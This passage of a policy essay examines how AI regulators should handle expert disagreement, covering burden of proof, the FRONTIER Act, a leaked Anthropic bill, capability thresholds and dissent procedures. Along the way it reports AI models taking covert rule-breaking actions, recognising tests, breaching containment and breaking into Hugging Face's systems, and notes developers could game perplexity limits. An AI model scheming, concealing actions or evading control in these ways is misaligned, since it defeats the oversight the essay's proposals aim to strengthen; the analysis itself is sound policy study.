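The court dismissed the case (Times Higher Education, 2002). It held that the committee's role was to advise, and that its members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. The Council could depart from the committee's opinion if it gave specific reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate" with that opinion. It did not have to prove that the danger was real or wait for it to appear, but it could not rely on "mere conjecture". Segnana notes that the Council had used parts of the committee's own analysis.

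Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, reads the *Pfizer* judgment as a review of the institutions' reasoning. The judges asked whether the conclusion followed from the stated premises, and left others to decide whether those premises were scientifically true. On this reading, a court with no scientific training can still catch a regulator that ignores its advisers arbitrarily. The American judges in *Marsh* let an agency rely on its own qualified experts, whereas under *Pfizer* a government can overrule its official experts if its own reasoning is as good as theirs.

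None of these three judgments requires a government to act on a minority view. In the 2008 case, the Appellate Body wrote that WTO members have the right to take protective measures but "are not required to do so". A government may accept the risk described in the same assessment. The judges in *Pfizer* also gave the Council broad discretion over how much risk society should bear. An AI regulator could therefore cite these cases to defend a refusal based on two credible objections out of 20, but a company's critics could not use them to force one.

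European drug law comes closer to imposing a duty. In *Artegodan v Commission*, also in 2002, the Court of First Instance read the precautionary principle as requiring authorities to suspend or withdraw a medicine's authorisation if new data raise serious doubts about its safety or efficacy, and those doubts make the balance of benefits and risks unfavourable. The Commission had ordered the withdrawal of several anti-obesity drugs after doctors' consensus about their efficacy changed. The court ruled for the companies and held that a change of consensus was not enough without new data. Because the duty depends on evidence about the product and an overall judgement of its benefits and risks, one reviewer's objection would not trigger it automatically. A legislature that wanted credible dissent to bind an AI regulator would have to say so in the statute and specify how many objections are needed.

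## Who must prove what, and how strongly

A statute can determine how expert disagreement affects approval without mentioning experts, because it has to assign the burden of proof to the developer or the regulator. The party with this burden must produce the required evidence, and the evidence standard is how strong that evidence must be. If that party fails, the default outcome follows, which is that the model cannot be released if the developer had to show safety, but can be if the regulator had to show danger.

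In the five-reviewer example, A, B and C put the risk below the 1% limit, and D and E put it above. Suppose the side with the burden of proof must convince a fixed number of the five.

| Reviewers to convince | Developer must show safety | Regulator must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Approve | Approve |
| Four | Refuse | Approve |
| Five | Refuse | Approve |

If convincing three of the five reviewers is enough, the burden of proof makes no difference. If four are required and neither side can convince that many, the burden decides the case. Making the developer convince four is the same as a minority block with *k* set at 2. If the regulator must convince four instead, any two reviewers who think the model safe can keep it on the market. Whether a demand for "strong evidence" is cautious or permissive therefore depends on who has to supply it.

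The default can also favor the party that bears the burden of proof. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law required the company to submit evidence of safety, but the application would take effect automatically unless the agency objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress then changed the default so that a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

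The FDA itself carries the burden of proof when it regulates dietary supplements. In 1997 it proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, after reports of heart attacks and strokes. Congress's auditors judged the reports too weak to support the proposed dose limits, and the FDA withdrew most of the plan in 2000. The pills stayed on sale while experts argued, until the FDA banned ephedra in 2004.

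### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, a bill in Congress, would divide the burden of proof for AI models between the two sides. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues note that the new version, unlike the July text, would leave stronger state laws in force.

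The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have done one of three things:

- given help, beyond what is publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
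- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This covers both misuse and loss of control, and it sets a far lower threshold for harm than the surveys about extinction. But it leaves out harm spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate frauds of $5 million each, none would count, even though the total would be $5 billion. The bill also doesn't quantify "material", so officials could disagree about whether D's 2% qualifies.

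Under the benchmark in the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would use this benchmark in their assessments. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one, give it access to staff and unredacted records, and receive a report from it at least every six months.

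To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its metrics and methods. It can lose the licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the benchmark, unless it had reported the fault and the developer ignored it. This gives it a reason to write its doubts down. The threat of lawsuits gives it much less reason, since the bill makes it immune except for wilful misconduct.

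The benchmark does not specify whose probabilities count. For the earlier panel of five experts, the average estimate would fail this test and the median would pass it. Two licensed organisations could consult the same experts about the same model and reach opposite conclusions, each following a plan the Under Secretary had approved. The developer chooses which one to hire. The bill permits, but does not require, the Under Secretary to close this gap by refusing a licence to any applicant that does not explain how it combines conflicting estimates.

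If the organisation finds that the model fails the benchmark in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary then decides whether to issue an emergency order, which can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. One organisation's dissent can therefore start the process, but it does not stop the model unless the Secretary acts.

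The burden of proof then shifts several times. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. If both sides use all their time, the ruling comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

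A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. The longest suspension without a new finding is therefore 45 + 90 = 135 days.

| Stage | Who must show what | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Developer: benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Critical report, but the model stays in use |
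| Provisional order | Secretary: preliminary case for imminent risk | No order |
| Hearing | Secretary: "adequate evidence" | Order lapses |
| Final order | Secretary: written finding of imminent risk | Provisional order lapses by day 45 |
| Court | Developer: order is arbitrary or unlawful | Order stands |

This is a sensible way to handle a sudden warning, because weak evidence is enough for a short interruption, while a longer one requires better evidence and published reasons. The hearing is a limited safeguard, though, because the Secretary may appoint the hearing officer and the bill does not define "adequate". Courts cannot intervene before a final order, except on constitutional claims.

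The word "imminent" could also cause trouble. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the catastrophe itself apparently does not have to be close. Read literally, the definition covers a model already on sale that has a 2% chance of helping to start an epidemic next year. A company's lawyers would reply that this reading makes almost every material risk imminent.

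### The Anthropic draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order, rather than issue one itself, and show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. No other agency could suspend a model.

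According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

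Suppose Commerce called D and E as witnesses and the company called A, B and C. Under *Marsh*, a judge who could not tell which experts were right would accept the agency's choice between them if it was reasonable. Under the Anthropic draft, the same judge would have to rule against the agency, and the model would stay on the market even though the responsible official had concluded that it was dangerous.

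The draft would also give the department weaker evidence. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as under FRONTIER, but they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court. In June the government cut off two of Anthropic's models with a letter that gave no reasons, and a judge would have demanded some. A court could check the government's reasons without ignoring its expertise, and could weigh both kinds of harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson describing the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Hashim prefers the draft to FRONTIER on company security and on the risks of automated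 AI research. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

### Safety cases and two kinds of threshold

Whoever has the burden of proof needs to know what would meet it. A safety case puts the developer's whole argument that a model is safe in one document. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model could cause one but would not. The fourth kind relies on the advice of other AI systems that have earned trust. As models become more capable, developers can no longer make the first argument and have to rely on the others, which are harder to prove.

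A safety case relies on expert judgement at each step, which makes it easier to see where experts disagree. Suppose a developer shows that one attack in 100 gets past a model's refusals and that a separate monitor misses one attack in 20. If the two safeguards fail independently, one attack in 2,000 succeeds. A reviewer who thinks the same trick defeats both would put the rate at up to one in 100. Their estimates differ by up to a factor of 20 because they disagree about whether the safeguards fail independently, which a red team can test.

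A safety case can miss hazards because its writer already knows the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Putting the burden of proof on the developer achieves little if the regulator accepts a safety case because it is long.

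A **risk threshold** is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, like the 1% limit in the examples. It addresses what the public cares about, but applying it requires the estimates that experts dispute. A **capability threshold** is a level of ability that a model must not reach without specified safeguards. Testers can check this more directly, which leaves experts less to dispute when the decision is made.

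Expert judgement has not gone away, however. Somebody has to decide in advance which capability corresponds to an unacceptable risk. The earlier misuse example assumed 1,000 would-be attackers a year, of whom one in 20 got past the safeguards. To keep the expected number of extra attacks below 0.01, the model could raise each successful evader's chance by no more than

0.01 / (1,000 × 1/20) = 1/5,000

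Experts would then have to say what laboratory test score corresponds to a 1-in-5,000 increase in risk, and those who disagreed about the risk would probably disagree about the score too.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how to set such thresholds. The work involved researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people from government, business, academia and civil society, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

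| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

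The respondents agreed much more about who should be involved than about what the limits should be. Almost a third (32.2%) neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Opinion varied most on whether to define some thresholds by training compute. It varied nearly as much on the default outcome, meaning whether crossing a capability threshold should decide if development pauses.

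Participants from companies were also less keen on outside oversight. They gave an average score of 0.5 to the idea that a company should tell an independent public body when it exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33. The company averages that Schuett and colleagues report in this comparison are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that only about a dozen company participants answered. The survey is also two years old and had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea. In a parallel public consultation, one participant complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

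### The dispute over perplexity

Capability thresholds require a way to measure capability, and in late 2026 two leading companies disagreed about one such measure. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only by showing that it had adequate safeguards, so the burden of proof would be on the developer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity.

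Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time and records the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that it gave to each word that actually came next. For *N* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better model that gives each one a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity takes little compute, works on any text and doesn't depend on a marking scheme that people could dispute. It also changes smoothly as models improve, whereas a fixed exam stops being informative once models get nearly everything right.

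Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour).

Suppose two models predict text equally well, and the developer then uses reinforcement learning to train one of them to work alone for days and use hacking tools. That model is now far more dangerous, but its perplexity may be no lower. A company that had reached a limit on ability measured by perplexity could keep making its models more capable in this way. It could also stay under the limit by deliberately making a model predict text badly, which is not hard.

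Kaplan's objections seem strong against using perplexity alone, and weaker against using it alongside other tests. Both companies have competent staff, detailed reasons and private data, but also billions of dollars at stake, so a regulator could not settle the matter by asking which of them is credible. It could instead check which measures best predict the results it cares about, such as how often red teams succeed. A developer can carry the burden of proof, meet the standard of proof and still release a dangerous model if the law specifies the wrong measure.

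### What either side can prove

The evidence on misuse is good enough to show how much the burden of proof matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks resembling steps in making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence, about nine people in all. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

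This trial could not prove that the models helped, because the range includes 1 (no effect), or that they did not double a novice's chances, because the range extends beyond 2. The decision would therefore depend on whether the regulator had to prove the first claim or the developer had to prove the second. A larger trial could narrow the range, but it would take time, and developers had already replaced the tested models by the time these results appeared.

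Expert estimates can partly connect AI performance on a laboratory task to the risk of an attack. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to estimate the annual risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3% without further AI progress and 1.5% if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. With better safeguards, the 1.5% estimate fell to 0.4%. Most experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model did so within months. They forecast the capability poorly, but this does not show that their estimates of its consequences were also poor. A regulator that had used the test to set a capability threshold would have known when to act, whether or not it trusted the percentages.

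Developers can also use ordinary statistics to test safeguards against misuse. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks of a given kind succeed, a developer needs 299 random attempts without a success, since 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 5%. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 attempts. Testing on this scale is expensive but possible. However, the result applies to attacks chosen at random, and a clever attacker will not choose them that way.

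Clean test results are much weaker evidence of safety when the danger is loss of control. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to scheme (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions.

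A developer therefore cannot use the 0.4% to prove that a model is safe, and running the test 30,000 times would not change that. A regulator could not use the 13% to prove danger either, because the researchers designed the situations to tempt the model, and secretly breaking a rule in a test is far less serious than a catastrophe. At present, whichever side has to meet a demanding standard of proof on loss of control will fail, so a legislature that sets one is in effect choosing the default outcome for every capable model.

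### The cost of error

How demanding should the standard be? The philosopher Richard Rudner gave an influential answer in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). His argument, which philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk, goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never establishes a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough.
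3. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore have to make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People should want much more evidence for the first.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in 1956, arguing that scientists should report only probabilities and leave acceptance to whoever has to act. This is attractive for an AI regulator, which could get the probabilities from its reviewers and let the legislature decide how bad each kind of error would be. But Rudner had already answered that stating a probability of 2% means accepting a hypothesis about the evidence, so scientists must still decide whether they have enough support to accept it.

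Heather Douglas strengthened that reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at decisions scientists make long before they state a conclusion. In a study of the chemical dioxin, pathologists had to judge whether slides of rat liver showed cancer. Groups that later re-examined the slides counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. A scientist who calls every borderline slide cancerous rather than healthy will miss fewer tumours but raise more false alarms.

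AI evaluators face the same choice. Suppose they read 1,000 records of a model's behaviour, of which 10 show clear deception and 40 are ambiguous. The measured deception rate is 1% if they ignore the ambiguous cases and 5% if they count them as deception. Under Jeffrey's division of labour, reporting only one of these figures would hide that choice. Reporting both would partly preserve the division.

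Let *B* be the loss from wrongly refusing a safe model and *L* the loss from wrongly approving a dangerous one. Refusal has the lower expected loss when the probability of danger is above *B* / (*B* + *L*). A law that lets a regulator act only if danger is more likely than not therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad. One that requires 95% certainty treats a wrongful refusal as 19 times as bad as a catastrophe. Hardly anyone would openly defend those weightings, but a legislature can adopt them by borrowing a familiar standard of proof.

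A 2% risk may be enough to justify refusal, but the regulator still needs good evidence that the risk is 2% and not 0.02%. The loss from refusing a model also matters, because a larger *B* raises the probability of danger needed to justify refusal.

Somebody also has to choose the values of *B* and *L*. FRONTIER's benchmark sensibly makes assessors compare benefits with risks, but it lets unelected private organisations choose these values. A legislature could at least state how much worse it considers a catastrophe than a lost benefit.

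### Evidence-based AI policy and the charge of inaction

Many researchers want AI policy to rest on better evidence, including Arvind Narayanan, who opposes using extinction probabilities in policy. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani, Arora, Narayanan and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Governments could, for example, encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

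Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect real risks. The available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. So a government that waits for strong evidence will tend to act on familiar harms and not on unprecedented ones. They compare the demand for strong evidence to the tobacco industry's calls for more research.

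The comparison is a fair warning about how companies can use the slogan, but it doesn't accurately describe what Bommasani and colleagues propose. Like them, Casper and his coauthors want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as reporting duties and access for outside researchers. The two papers mainly leave open what should happen to a powerful model while that evidence is being gathered, and "wait for the evidence" answers that question only if release is already the default.

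The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there will be. If a regulator has to prove danger, a developer has little reason to run a test that might show its model is dangerous. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to test, because missing evidence then counts against it. The developer can also usually run the test more cheaply than anyone else, because it has the model, the computers and the engineers. This is a good argument for putting the burden on the developer, at least for misuse, where a determined company can meet it.

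For loss of control, the same burden of proof could become a permanent ban. A company could run every known test and still be refused approval because an objector argued that the model had probably recognised that it was being tested. Critics of evidence-based policy are right that a regulator can always ask for more proof of danger, but it can also keep asking for more proof that a model is safe. A law that puts this burden on developers should therefore specify what evidence is enough for a limited release, and that permission should expire unless better evidence becomes available.

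## Procedures for recording, testing and answering dissent

A law can settle who has to prove what and still leave officials free to ignore objections they have heard. Suppose the regulator in the five-reviewer example meets with D and E, then approves the model on A's advice without explaining what was wrong with their arguments. It has consulted everyone but made the same decision it would have made under the deference rule. Good procedures make it harder for a regulator to ignore objections in this way without being noticed.

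### Six steps and the failures they prevent

The regulator should begin by choosing reviewers openly. It should publish its selection criteria, invite applications, and disclose who it appoints and what interests they have. Otherwise officials can get the answer they want by picking reviewers who already believe it, and outsiders will not be able to tell.

It should then give reviewers comparable access to the model and the test records. If only A's team can use the model without its safeguards, officials can dismiss D and E as uninformed, with some justification. The access need not be identical, because D needs the results of attacks on the safeguards, while E needs to see how the model reasoned during the tests.

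Before the reviewers meet, each of them should write down a probability, the reasons for it, and a finding that would change it. People who hear a confident colleague first tend to move towards that colleague's view. In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 144 students answered factual questions, and seeing other people's answers made their own more alike without making the group more accurate. If D's estimate drops from 2% to 0.9% after hearing A speak, the regulator needs to know whether A offered new evidence or just sounded sure. In the discussion, reviewers would separate arguing for a view from evaluating it, as in the SSHAC process for earthquakes. The regulator can ask for a second estimate afterwards and keep both figures.

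The regulator should record any remaining disagreement and the reasons for it. A minute stating that "the panel considered the risk acceptable" could describe a vote of 5 to 0 or of 3 to 2. The same duty could apply to the private verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, whose reports might otherwise omit disagreements among their own staff.

The deciding official should then **answer each objection in writing**. The official may reject an objection, but only for a reason that addresses it. For example, "A's team found no dangerous behaviour" does not answer E, who thinks the model recognised A's tests. A written answer makes it more likely that someone will notice that the objection hasn't been addressed before the model is on the market.

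Finally, the decision should list triggers for reopening it, such as a successful attack on the safeguards or a result that a dissenter predicted. Without such triggers, officials who approved a model may avoid reviewing the decision, because that could mean admitting a mistake. They also protect the developer, since dissenters who lost the argument cannot demand repeated reviews without new evidence.

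The six steps don't oblige the regulator to agree with anyone. A minister who always follows A could complete them all and still follow A, but would have to explain publicly why E was wrong.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has put some of these steps into law. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and can formally warn it about a dangerous model. It does not vote on approvals, because the EU does not license individual models.

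The European Commission chose the members of its scientific panel fairly openly. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and for expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. Applicants could not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. They had to declare five years of jobs, advisory posts and research funding, and their current investments. The Commission has published these declarations with the members' names. Yoshua Bengio is a member, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair.

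Panel members can start a "qualified alert" on their own initiative. This is a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter duties. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, which governs the panel, requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60, to issue an alert.

Requesting information is easier. A rapporteur, the member who leads one of the panel's tasks, can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a developer if a third of the members, or 20, agree.

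The preamble to the regulation justifies requiring a majority for an alert by the possible consequences for the developer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures. The Commission may also classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A request for documents burdens the developer much less, and the AI Office can refuse unnecessary or disproportionate requests. The two thresholds therefore make sense together, because a minority can try to find out whether its fear is justified but has to persuade others before an alert can be issued.

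Two details weaken this arrangement. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to a task, normally two, may read the documents that a developer hands over. Even if all three vote for an alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed must come from people who have not seen the evidence. The Commission chooses the rapporteur in consultation with the chair, so 20 worried members cannot request anything until it has appointed someone to a suitable task.

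An alert needs a majority of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against it. If 20 of the 60 members abstain because they feel unable to judge loss-of-control risk, 31 of the other 40, or 78%, must support an alert about it. The panel could reduce this problem through its rules of procedure, which may allow a "silence procedure". In EU practice, this usually means that members who do not reply count as agreeing.

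### The argument against a higher bar

The Commission's draft would have required a qualified majority for an alert. If that had meant two thirds, the panel would have needed 40 votes. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) argued against this in three steps:

1. An alert does not automatically change a model's legal status, because the Commission still has to decide what to do.
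2. A high bar could cause deadlock or long deliberation, so the Commission might miss important evidence of danger.
3. Models change quickly, and precaution favours hearing a warning early.

The institute concluded that a simple majority was enough, and the final regulation adopted one.

The argument is convincing, but it seems to support an even lower threshold. If an alert mainly makes the AI Office investigate, 20 members could reasonably be enough, as they are for a request for information. The best reason to keep the majority requirement is that officials will find it hard to ignore 31 experts out of 60. If small groups sent alerts every month, the office might get used to closing them.

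### What the panel has to publish

The regulation does much less to preserve disagreement after the members vote. It requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, as well as the conclusions of its hearings. This requirement does not explicitly cover alerts or minority opinions.

The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, and closes it if it decides to take no action. If the office refuses a request for information, it has to give the panel its reasons, but the regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closed an alert. The Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to publish alerts without identifying the model, along with a summary of each decision, but the final text includes neither measure.

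The panel could commit itself to publishing minority opinions in its rules of procedure. The regulation says these must cover voting and be public, but it does not require them to mention minorities. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, contains no rules of procedure, and there is no public sign of such a commitment. (A separate Advisory Forum of industry and civil society groups adopted its own rules on 16 November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.)

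There is no public sign that the AI Act's scientific panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, about a meeting on 23 November, does not mention one. Because nobody has to publish alerts, outsiders cannot tell whether members have never proposed one, the majority has voted one down, or the AI Office has closed one.

The panel has already had some influence, though. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.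 Such informal help is quicker than a vote of 60 people, but it depends on the office wanting it.

Experts who take part in adopting an opinion at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) must state whether they are for or against it. The EU's general food law of 2002 also requires EFSA to publish minority opinions with the majority's.

Recorded dissent can help overturn an approval, as it did for Amflora, a genetically modified potato containing a gene for resistance to certain antibiotics. In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority judged that such genes were unlikely to cause harm, but two of its experts dissented. The European Commission approved the potato in 2010 without letting the member states' committees vote on drafts that took account of the 2009 opinion. In *Hungary v Commission* (2013), the General Court annulled the approval without having to decide whether the dissenters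 were right about the gene. It reasoned that the committees might have voted differently on such drafts, because they had already been divided and the 2009 opinion, with its minority views, expressed more uncertainty than earlier ones.

### The differing professional opinion programme

A single employee of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, can force a review of an agency position by filing a written objection under its differing professional opinion programme, which goes back to about 1980. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who were not involved in the original decision, and the employee can suggest one of them. The panel investigates and writes a report, and the manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal to a more senior official. NRC policy forbids retaliation, and the agency can release the file to the public with sensitive parts removed.

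In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme to argue that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until the owner showed that the equipment would survive. The review panel disagreed, and the NRC's executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running, but the NRC published the file, so anyone could compare his case with the agency's reply.

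Dissenters sometimes achieve more than Peck did, though it can take years. In the early 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, began warning about cracked tubes in steam generators, which keep a reactor's radioactive water away from the turbines. The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactors reviewed the dispute and reported in 2001. It accepted the general approach to repairs that he had criticised, but found merit in several of his points and recommended more work on them. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a review that slow ended.

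An AI regulator could more safely let one person trigger an investigation, as the NRC does, than let one person veto a model. The objector would get an answer but couldn't stop the model, so a false alarm would take a few people some weeks of work. The regulator would have to change two features of the NRC's programme. The programme is for people inside the agency, whereas many credible experts on AI work elsewhere. And managers make the final decision, though they may have supported the disputed position.

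A ban on retaliation also does not guarantee that people feel safe. In a later internal NRC study, some employees who had raised formal objections said they had suffered for it.

### The duty to discuss opposing views

Outsiders used to have a comparable protection under American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. A 1978 regulation from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality required the final study to discuss any "responsible opposing view" that the draft had not adequately covered, and to give the agency's response.

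Courts enforced this duty. The US Forest Service based a logging policy for the Southwest on the view that the northern goshawk, a bird of prey, can live in many kinds of forest. Critics, including other government agencies, cited evidence that it depends on older, denser forest. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. US Forest Service* (2003), a federal appeals court ruled that the service had broken the law by leaving that evidence out of its final study. The service could have kept its policy if it had described the opposing view and explained why it disagreed.

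This rule worked well with the deference in *Marsh*, because an agency could rely on its own experts but still had to show readers what the others thought. Under the same rule for AI models, the minister could follow A but would have to print E's objection next to the reply.

The rule no longer exists. In February 2025, following an order from President Trump, the council announced that it was withdrawing all its regulations under the Act, effective 11 April. The Act still requires agencies to seek comments from other agencies with relevant expertise and make those comments public. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and no government-wide regulation requires it to discuss responsible opposing views. If Congress wants a lasting duty of this kind for AI, it should write the duty into statute, so that a president cannot remove it by ordering an agency to withdraw a regulation.

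### How the international reports present disagreement

Yoshua Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. It is meant to inform governments in general, so it does not recommend a decision on any model. The January 2025 edition reported broad agreement among experts that the models of the time could not escape human control. For the next several years, it reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. According to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, the following edition covers misuse and malfunctions, and an Expert Advisory Panel contributed to it.

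Describing three positions is better than averaging them because it shows readers that the experts are divided. But that passage does not say how many experts held each position or who they were. "Some" could mean three people or half the field. A regulator would need this information to weight the views, and it also needs to know what result would lead an expert to change position.

In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate group of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs, examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The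 panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

Engineers could put the same agents in a properly secured copy of the environment and count how often they still look for a way out. Good security should stop them from succeeding under either interpretation, but frequent attempts would support the more serious one.

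### Turning a dissent into a test

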